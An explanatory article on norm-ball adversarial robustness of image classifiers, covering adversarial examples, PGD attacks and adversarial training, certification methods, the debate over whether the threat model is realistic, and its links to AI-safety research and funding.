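# Norm-Ball Robustness as a Test Problem for Worst-Case Reliability: The Case For It and the Record

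## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust inside a norm ball?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training gradually adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, the weights, until the network correctly labels most of a large set of example pictures.

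An image classifier has norm-ball robustness at a particular picture if no change to the picture below a fixed mathematical size alters the label. The norm ball is the set of all pictures within that distance of the original. Research on the subject grew rapidly after 2013, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reported a literature of more than 3,000 papers. Many researchers in the field treat the ball as a test problem for the wider goal of worst-case reliability, which means acceptable behaviour on every input in a stated set, as opposed to good behaviour on average.

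### Adversarial examples

Research on this subject began with a surprising result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make an accurate image classifier return a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every network and picture they tried, with changes that a person can hardly see. For AlexNet, an influential image network of the time, they showed randomly chosen pictures whose altered versions were all classified as "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples.

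Random noise does much less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples also carried over from one trained network to another. The team split the training digits into two halves, trained networks of the same design on each, and built adversarial examples against one network. With the changes slightly enlarged, these examples fooled the other network 43% of the time, while random noise of equal size produced errors about 3% of the time.

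They tentatively guessed that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets scattered densely through the space of possible pictures. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler account, which starts from linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, and the sign of the total (the score) decides between two labels. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, the most damaging choice is to change every value by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong label. Each change then shifts the score by ε times the size of that pixel's weight. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the total shift is ε × m × n. Because this total grows with the number of pixel values even when ε is fixed, changes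 too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score of a large picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers favour components that are easy to train. If so, an attack designed for linear models should also work on these networks. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient, which is how fast the network's error changes as each pixel value changes, and then moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the error. One such step, with ε equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, another well-known image network of the time, gave to a photograph. The method finds the exact worst case for a linear model. On one that told 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

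Researchers disagree about how far the linear account explains real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against it, having measured networks to be less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This dispute does not affect the arithmetic for linear classifiers.

### Norms, balls and robust accuracy

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure its size, and a norm is one. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixel values. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Its L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ball of radius ε around a picture x is the set of all pictures x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most ε.

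Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, each a list of 3,072 pixel values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual radius is 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it is 4/255 in L-infinity. Croce and colleagues adopted these figures from earlier work for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used of its kind. The radii are intended to be small enough that the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball. Locus Lab (2019) describes an L-infinity change of 8/255 as invisible to the human eye.

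The ball is one part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker may change, what they know and what they want. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the standard setting, the attacker may change the input to any point in the ball, knows everything about the network, including its weights, and wants it to output any wrong label.

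*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the local robust radius of a picture as the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The classifier is robust at that picture, for a given ε, if this radius is greater than ε.

A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is robust everywhere in this sense but useless, so a measure of the whole classifier must also count correctness. A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which it gives the right label at every point of the ball. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures it gets right, is the same quantity with a ball of radius zero, so true robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy.

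### A linear classifier, worked through

Take a linear classifier on 3,072 pixel values in which every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose that a positive score means "cat" and that some photograph of a cat scores 0.5. (For simplicity, ignore the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.)

An attacker in the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 lowers each value that has a positive weight by the full 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. This lowers the score by 8/255 times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. That norm is 30.72 here, so the cat's score drops by about 0.96, from 0.5 to −0.46, and the label flips.

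If a coin toss, rather than an attacker, decides the direction of each 8/255 shift, the shifts mostly cancel. The score then typically moves by about 0.017, which is 55 times less than the attacker achieves. To flip this label, the score would have to move about 29 times the typical amount, and a standard bound puts the chance of that below one in 10^179. Random testing would almost certainly never find the failure, although it lies inside the ball and takes one line of arithmetic to find. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a less extreme example, in which a system fails once in a billion cases and a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

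Robustness also depends on the choice of norm. In the L2 ball of radius 0.5, the largest shift in the score is 0.5 times the L2 norm of the weights, or about 0.28. The cat's score therefore stays at or above 0.22, so the classifier is robust at this photograph in the usual L2 ball but not in the usual L-infinity ball. Zhao gives the general rule for linear classifiers: the robust radius is the size of the score divided by a norm of the weights, the L1 norm for L-infinity changes and the L2 norm for L2 changes. For the cat, this gives a radius of about 4/255 in L-infinity and 0.90 in L2.

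A second classifier gives one pixel value a weight of 0.55 and all the others a weight of zero. Its weights have the same L2 norm as those of the first.

| Change to the picture | Shift in score, 3,072 weights of ±0.01 | Shift in score, one weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs, 8/255 per value | about 0.017 (typical) | about 0.017 |
| Worst case, L-infinity, 8/255 | about 0.96 | about 0.017 |
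| Worst case, L2, 0.5 | about 0.28 | about 0.28 |

For the second classifier, random testing is adequate in the L-infinity ball, since a random test hits the worst case half the time. Average-case testing fails when a classifier adds up weak evidence from many inputs, which is also where an L-infinity attacker can gain the most. The two balls also differ in shape. A corner of the L-infinity ball lies at a straight-line distance of 1.74 from the centre, far outside the L2 ball, while the L2 ball allows a change of 0.5 to one pixel value, sixteen times what the L-infinity ball permits. Neither ball contains the other, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

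### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that objective. With θ for the weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, the problem becomes:

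minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the maximum, represents an attacker looking for the most harmful change within the ball. The trainer handles the outer part by looking for weights under which even that change does little harm. Adversarial training works on both problems together. If the trainer could drive this quantity to nearly zero, no permitted attack would succeed, including attacks that nobody has yet invented.

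The inner problem has an exact answer for a linear classifier, as shown above, but not for a network, so the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L-infinity ball, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
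3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, so that the picture stays in the ball. Then return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The fast gradient sign method is one round of this procedure with step size ε. Several smaller steps work better on a network because the gradient changes along the way. In the 2018 conference version of the same paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255.

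PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point. The loss inside the ball has many separate peaks, and PGD may climb one that isn't the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about one family of attacks, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist.

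Training then alternates between the two problems. For each batch of pictures, the procedure runs PGD against the current network and updates the weights on the perturbed pictures. It has to keep generating new perturbations because the ones that cause errors change as the weights change. With seven PGD steps, each update requires seven extra gradient computations.

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* demonstrates a PGD attack and adversarial training on a small MNIST network, with an L-infinity radius of 0.1. After ordinary training, the network misclassifies about 1% of clean digits and 71% of digits under attack. Adversarial training reduces the error under attack to 2.8%. Training on random noise protects much less than training on attacks. In an earlier MNIST experiment with a larger radius, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error rate under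 the fast gradient sign attack was 89% with no defence, 86% after training on random changes of size ε, and 18% after training on the attack itself.

### Upper and lower limits

The 2.8% in the tutorial is the error under one attack, and a better attack might produce a higher figure. Trying every picture in the ball is impossible, because with 8-bit pixel values there are roughly 10^3,780 of them around a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact error over the whole ball is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, which means that no known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow.

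So researchers bound the true figure from above and below. An attack that finds a misclassified point in the ball proves that the classifier isn't robust on that picture, but a failed attack leaves open whether such a point exists. The share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried is therefore an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. Papers usually report this share as "robust accuracy".

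The lower limit comes from certificates. A certificate is a proof that no change inside the ball alters the classifier's answer on a given picture. A common way to get one is to track the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and that have such a proof. Failure to find a proof does not show that the classifier lacks robustness at that picture. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a verifier that uses loose approximations will miss pictures at which the classifier is in fact robust, so certified accuracy depends on the quality of the verifier as well as on the classifier.

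Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 test pictures right under the strongest attack available, and a verifier can certify 450 of those. The true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%, and the status of the other 150 pictures is unknown. A stronger attack could lower the 60%, and a tighter verifier could raise the 45%. For a linear classifier the two limits are equal, because one formula gives both the worst attack and the proof that nothing in the ball is worse.

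The worst-case loss in training can be bounded in the same way, with the directions reversed because a high loss goes with a low accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, place the true worst-case loss between a lower bound, the loss that an attack achieves, and an upper bound that a verifier computes. Adversarial training reduces the attack loss, while certified training reduces the verifier's bound, often lowering clean accuracy somewhat.

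Croce and colleagues report only upper limits on robust accuracy in RobustBench, on the grounds that these are typically much closer to the truth than certified figures, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. That choice is reasonable, but it risks the more harmful kind of error. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and readers can't tell from the reported number that the attack was weak, whereas a loose verifier only makes the classifier look less robust.

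## Why defend a problem that few real attackers pose?

The attacker in the norm-ball problem starts from a given picture and changes its pixel values by less than a person would notice. People who want to get past a real classifier seldom limit themselves this way. Spammers who advertise in images make the whole image from scratch, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) collected these cases in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody could detect, but found none.

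Many defenders of the problem accept this. Carlini and colleagues themselves call the threat model "highly limited". The case for studying it anyway consists of three claims:

1. The problem is well posed. A norm and a radius fix exactly which inputs count, so researchers can prove robustness and compare attacks fairly.
2. Failing it reveals a deep fault. If a change that no person can see alters a network's answer, the network must be relying on something other than what people see.
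3. Researchers should solve a simple worst-case problem before they try harder ones.

Carlini and colleagues write that a well-defined threat model helps researchers do principled work on strong defences. Gilmer and colleagues, though critical of the norm-ball problem, note that it also lets researchers label new test inputs automatically, since every point close enough to a picture of a cat is also a picture of a cat. Outside the ball, a person would have to look at each picture to label it.

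As evidence of a deep fault, Carlini and colleagues observe that machines nearly match people in accuracy on many tasks but fall far behind them under attack. They take this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. The idea of using the norm ball as a practice problem is older. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the ball in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would generalise.

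### Worst-case guarantees and AI safety

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), explained in 2018 why worst-case guarantees matter. A powerful system that fails catastrophically could quickly do irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training data is not enough. The system must never fail too badly, even in new situations or with small probability. Christiano thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with broadly existing methods might be impossible. He was mainly concerned about systems that competently pursue a goal nobody intended, which is a very different failure from mislabelling an image.

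He saw three possible approaches: adversarial training, verification (proving that no input causes bad behaviour), and transparency (examining a network's internal workings). His examples of the first two were papers on adversarial examples and on proofs about neural networks.

He did not think adversarial training would be enough by itself, because a search can always miss something. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, for example, the thirtieth takes about 34 years. The world is complicated enough to produce failures that no search during training would reach.

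Verification faces two obstacles, complexity and specification. Proving anything about a network large enough to be interesting is very hard, and nobody knows how to write down exactly what the proof should rule out. Christiano wrote that specification at first looks more likely to be fatal, but he sketched ways around it, such as building a slow but trusted model of a human overseer's judgement and using it as the specification for a faster system.

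The norm ball removes one of these obstacles. "Keep the same label everywhere within ε of this picture" is a complete one-line specification, so researchers can work on complexity alone. This is probably the best safety argument for the problem. Having such a simple specification also limits what a solution could achieve, because even a perfect method for proving robustness in a ball wouldn't tell us what to prove about a system that writes code or gives medical advice.

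*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), from DeepMind's group for robust and verified deep learning, defends the problem in similar terms. It treats a bug as any behaviour that conflicts with a system's specification. Robustness to small changes is one such specification, alongside safety constraints and consistency with the laws of physics. The paper calls small perturbations of images an "excellent testbed" for methods of testing, training and verification. This is a modest claim, since a testbed can be useful without resembling the settings where people will eventually use the methods.

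Kohli and colleagues had some evidence that the general approach works elsewhere. Agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a 3D maze failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes, but a deliberate search did. In other tests, adversarial search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find. These searches covered mazes and other situations rather than a norm ball, so the experiments support searching for the worst case more than they support using a norm ball. Kohli and colleagues also acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and they listed learning specifications from human feedback as future work.

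OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) had made a more optimistic version of the argument two years earlier. It described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term, but one hard enough to need serious effort. Even simple systems already behaved in ways their designers did not intend, so researchers could begin without waiting for more advanced AI. In their 2018 NeurIPS tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry likewise called for systems that do better than working "most of the time", and treated robustness as more than a security question.

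### The Open Philanthropy grants

The safety argument also attracted funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that lists risks from advanced AI among its focus areas, recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Mądry's research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". It described most of its other grants in the area in almost the same words. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California* (2021) also covers out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on inputs unlike the training data. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz* (2023) records a follow-up grant that includes support for two graduate students. The twelve grants below total about $5.0 million.

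| Institution | Researcher | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
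| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| University of Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz (follow-up) | Cihang Xie | $114,000 | Good Ventures |
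| UC Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

The announcements do not explain how adversarial robustness would improve AI safety, and they do not mention norm balls. Open Philanthropy did give a reason for a much smaller payment, a $2,351 reimbursement to Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai for technology costs. It expected their work to speed progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness". That project concerned attackers whose methods the defender did not anticipate. So the grants are good evidence that a major funder thought robustness mattered for AI safety, but weak evidence that it favoured the norm-ball problem. The recipients were not disinterested either, since Mądry, Brendel and Tsipras all co-wrote the defence of that problem by Carlini and colleagues.

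Catherine Olsson, an investigator on eight of the twelve grants, gave a personal view in the essay *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019). Olsson called adversarial examples well worth studying but found most of the usual reasons for worrying about them "overly literal", and valued them instead as a proof of concept. Olsson argued that because small changes that fool a classifier are easy to find, any system whose safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake is unsafe, whether or not anyone would attack it that way. Under a shorter post, *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a commenter suggested that researchers may present what they see as a research problem as a practical threat because they think journals and conferences expect one.

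### The objection that defence papers play abstract games

Gilmer and colleagues objected to that presentation. They found well over fifty papers that used essentially the same norm-ball rules, with a randomly drawn picture as the starting point, and many of these papers claimed to improve security. They called the rules "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern, and examined the usual motivating stories one at a time.

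The best-known story is of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise, and the result may not fool the car. Knocking the sign over takes neither, works in any light, and already happens. Designers of self-driving cars must allow for missing signs anyway. In another story, drivers alter their number plates slightly to defeat traffic cameras. Since people can review the photographs, Gilmer and colleagues expected drivers to prefer a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable to humans as well.

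Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures and waits for a mistake. Many defences lower clean accuracy and so make this attack easier. In one comparison they reproduce, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers who stayed inside the ball were present at least 7.1% of the time. The defended model's score came from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack would raise this threshold.

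Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to study realistic attackers or to give a different reason, probably not a security one, for studying small perturbations. The second option is compatible with all three claims, since none of them requires a real attacker who stays in the ball. In a footnote, Goodfellow called work on small perturbations a useful form of basic research when it illuminates fundamental techniques or shortcomings of deep networks. Gilmer and colleagues were more sceptical that a solution would generalise. They wrote that the best methods for the toy problem essentially optimise the ball metric directly, and that the results did not seem to carry over to other threats.

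*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a Modern Descartes blog essay on Gilmer and colleagues' paper, asks why researchers shouldn't solve the toy problem now and generalise later. It answers that attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, when a guarantee needs a lower one, and repeats the paper's count of 18 defences that proved weaker than first reported. This is a fair complaint about measuring robustness with attacks, but it does not apply to certificates. The essay also compares the field to someone who has searched thoroughly under a streetlight for a key that lies just beyond it. That objection holds for certificates too, since they cover only perturbations within the norm ball.

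Nicholas Carlini later moved closer to the critics' view. In the slides *Attacks that matter* (2021), Carlini wrote that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack and defend real systems. Carlini noted that "Lp perturbations don't matter" for malware detectors, but still supported basic research and added that learning something new from a defence matters more than whether it is robust.

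### Is robustness in the ball a minimal requirement?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that it is. They acknowledge that the threat model is too weak, because real attackers can leave the ball, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker control of every pixel. But they argue that robustness in the ball is a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security is critical. Carlini and colleagues made much the same argument in 2019, writing that a lack of robustness in the ball will "almost certainly" imply a lack of robustness under more realistic threats.

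Whether this is right depends on which inputs a real attacker can produce. Let B be the ball around a picture and A the set of inputs available to the attacker. If A contains all of B, the attacker can use any point of B that the classifier gets wrong, so robustness on B is logically a "minimal requirement" for robustness on A. If an attack inside the ball leaves a classifier right on 60% of test pictures, its true accuracy against this attacker is at most 60%.

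The condition holds more often than the stop-sign story suggests. Gilmer and colleagues list five limits that an attacker might face:

- the change must be undetectable;
- the picture must keep its content, such as a recognisable person;
- the input must look genuine;
- the input must carry some payload, such as an advertisement;
- there is no limit at all.

A small enough ball around a suitable picture satisfies all of them if the attacker can set the pixel values, as someone who uploads image files usually can.

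The attacker must still find the bad point. That could be difficult with only a few queries and no access to the network, and the argument from sets doesn't show whether it is. OpenAI describes a common workaround in which attackers train a substitute network, build adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target, where they often work.

If the attacker cannot set individual pixels, the argument fails. Take again the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, and suppose that half the weights are positive. It fails on the cat photograph inside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Now consider an attacker who can only change the lighting, brightening or darkening every value by the same amount, up to 8/255. The effects of the positive and negative weights cancel exactly, the score stays at 0.5, and the attack does nothing. The classifier is not robust in the ball, but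 it is robust against this attacker. (Here A lies entirely inside B, so the opposite inference works: a certificate for the ball would also cover the change in lighting.)

Real systems with cameras are somewhere between these cases. Goodfellow and Bengio (2017), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noted that all earlier work had assumed an attacker who could feed data straight into the classifier. OpenAI reports that adversarial pictures can still fool a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone; in one case the classifier labelled a washer as a "safe". Some failures therefore carry over to the physical world, but it took an experiment to show this. Software is harder still, because a small change to the features that a malware detector measures may not correspond to any working program. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that direct access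 to the input is a common and often unstated assumption. Their "almost certainly" is therefore a safe deduction for uploaded images, but it has to be tested for cameras and malware.

Success inside the ball implies nothing about inputs outside it. The linear classifier that gives one pixel value a weight of 0.55 and ignores the rest is an example. Suppose it gives a cat photograph a score of 0.5. No change inside either of the usual balls lowers the score by more than about 0.28, so the classifier is provably robust in both. But an attacker who lowers that pixel value by 1 (again ignoring the limits on pixel values) brings the score to −0.05 and flips the label by changing only one of 3,072 numbers.

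Gilmer and colleagues found the same thing in a trained network. They took the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken within its L-infinity radius of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, the digits stayed readable but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle typically caused an error within six attempts and required no knowledge of the model.

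Knowing that robustness in B is necessary also gives researchers little guidance on what to work on. A method that made classifiers robust to everything in A would also make them robust in B, so researchers could aim for A from the start. The minimal-requirement argument is a strong reason to test classifiers inside the ball, but a much weaker one to spend years training them to be robust there.

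The word "requirement" may also be too strong. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners deploy models vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that few have adopted certified defences. One reason may be that a classifier is usually part of a larger system with other protections. Gilmer and colleagues mention a phone that checks a depth map as well as a photograph of the face, and suggest that a voice assistant could tell its owner whenever it receives a command. A classifier that fails within the norm ball might be tolerable in such a system.

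### Can anyone specify something better?

Mangal and colleagues argue that it is impossible in general to define the set of realistic changes and work on it directly, even if that set is what matters. A proof needs a mathematical definition of the inputs it covers, and "pictures that show the same thing to a person" has none. A second neural network could assess whether two pictures are similar, but an attacker could then fool both it and the classifier, and a certificate that relied on it would be unsound.

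Gilmer and colleagues concede most of this. They know of no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves a picture's content, and they note that some of the best similarity measures are themselves deep networks.

The ball is nevertheless a poor measure of similarity. If a picture of CIFAR-10 size is black on the left and white on the right, hardly anyone would notice the edge moving sideways by one pixel. Yet this shift changes 96 values (32 rows in three colours) by the maximum of 1, which puts the new picture about 32 times the usual radius away in L-infinity and about 20 times in L2. Enlarging the ball doesn't help, because a ball big enough to include this shift also includes pictures that look plainly different.

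The argument shows that any set researchers can prove things about will be incomplete, but not that the set has to be a ball of pixel changes. Rotations are a counterexample from Mangal and colleagues' own paper. The rotated versions of a picture do not form a ball in pixel space, but the angle of rotation is a single number that can be limited precisely. They treat this as a reason to study the ball, since methods developed for pixels carry over to bounds on angles. That is reasonable, but the example also shows that researchers could have chosen more realistic problems that are just as well defined.

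Robustness can be measured without a formal definition of which changes preserve content. Gilmer and colleagues propose collecting families of changes that people agree preserve the content, then training on some families and testing on the others. They admit that this is unlikely to be a complete solution against an intelligent adversary, who can look for a kind of change that nobody thought to include.

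## What can be proved inside a norm ball?

The first claim for the norm-ball problem was that researchers can prove robustness in it. Proof matters because even a good attack can miss a failure. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They attacked one picture of an "eight" with PGD inside the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, using 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst picture that PGD found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same ball then found a picture that the network classified as a "two". One digit can't show how often PGD misses failures, but here a standard attack with many steps and restarts missed one even on a small network.

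A certificate rules out such surprises. Researchers have four main ways to get one: exact verification, interval bound propagation, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing.

### Exact verification

Many networks in this research use ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear function, whose worst case over a ball is easy to find. An exact verifier works through the possible combinations. Given enough time, it either proves that the label never changes inside the ball or finds a picture there on which it does.

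Take a toy network that receives a picture of two pixels, a and b, and computes

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Suppose both pixels equal 0.5 and the L-infinity radius is 0.1, so a and b can each lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose also that the label changes if y rises above 0.3. If a is at least as large as b, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = a − b, which is at most 0.2. If b is larger, y = b − a, which is also at most 0.2. The true maximum is therefore 0.2, and the network is robust at this picture.

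This example needed only two cases, but a network with n ReLUs can need up to 2^n, or about 10^15 for 50 ReLUs. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is one of the NP-hard problems described earlier. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certification, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude that this rules out using exact verification in real time on any network of interesting size.

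Practical verifiers skip most of the cases by using a method called branch and bound. They start by quickly computing an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do, and stop if it is low enough to rule out a successful attack. Otherwise they pick one ReLU, treat "input positive" and "input negative" as separate problems, and repeat the process on each. A tighter limit at each step means fewer splits.

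### Interval bound propagation

The simplest limit that takes little compute comes from interval bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for every unit, one layer at a time. Each range has a centre μ and a half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and offset b turns the centres into Wμ + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. The method gives the exact worst case for the linear cat classifier described earlier.

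The ranges become too wide with more layers. In the toy network, a − b ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and so does b − a. Each ReLU then outputs between 0 and 0.2, so the method calculates an upper limit of 0.4 for their sum. This is twice the true maximum and above the 0.3 at which the label would change, so the method can't certify the picture even though the network is robust there. The error comes from treating the two ReLUs as independent, when only one of them can be positive at a time.

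Tighter methods replace the plain ranges with straight-line bounds. If x = a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, then relu(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.1, and relu(−x) is at most −0.5x + 0.1. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves 0.2, which is the true maximum of relu(x) + relu(−x). Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used bounds of this general kind in 2017 to train networks with provable robustness. In a large network the bounds are rarely exact, because small errors build up from layer to layer.

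Gowal and colleagues nevertheless got better results by training with the cruder interval method. For each training picture, they computed a hypothetical set of class scores in which the correct class received its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They then penalised the network if these scores gave the wrong label. Training began with a ball of radius zero and the ordinary loss alone, then slowly enlarged the ball and raised the weight of the worst-case loss to one half. This training produced networks on which the crude bounds were fairly tight. The bounds were also quick to compute, which allowed larger networks and more tuning.

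Gowal and colleagues also tightened the bounds at the last layer by bounding the difference between class scores directly, instead of bounding each score separately. Suppose two class scores are h + 0.1 and h, where h can be anything from 0 to 1. Their separate ranges, 0.1 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, overlap, so the ranges alone can't rule out the second class winning. Bounding the difference does rule it out, because the first score is always 0.1 higher.

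### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K × d. Call the gap between a classifier's highest score and the runner-up its margin. The label cannot change until the margin reaches zero, so if the margin has Lipschitz constant K, the label is safe within

radius = margin / K

Papers often state a constant L for the whole list of class scores instead of for the margin. In L2, moving that list by a distance of 1 can raise one score and lower another by about 0.71 each, changing the gap between them by √2, or about 1.41. The certified radius is then the margin divided by (√2 × L), the form Brau and colleagues give for L2. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35.

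Almost any network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but finding its value is hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper limit that is usually far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, and dividing a margin by 1,024 leaves almost nothing. Researchers therefore design layers with a constant of 1. An orthogonal matrix has this property because it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, and a ReLU never stretches its input either. A training penalty on stretching only gets a layer's constant close to 1, so stricter methods compute the weights by a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1, or restrict every training step to orthogonal matrices.

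Training must also enlarge the margins, or the certificates will be correct but tiny. A large margin gives a large certificate only if the Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by an L2 distance of about 0.07 is enough to erase it. The other network, which is Lipschitz-bounded, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph. Standard attention layers, which language models rely on, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

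### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing works with almost any classifier because it needs only the classifier's answers. The procedure makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. This vote defines a "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier, not to the original.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the smoothed label is constant within an L2 radius of

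(σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 99% into about 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and p_A is at least 0.99, then p_B is at most 0.01 and the radius is at least 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

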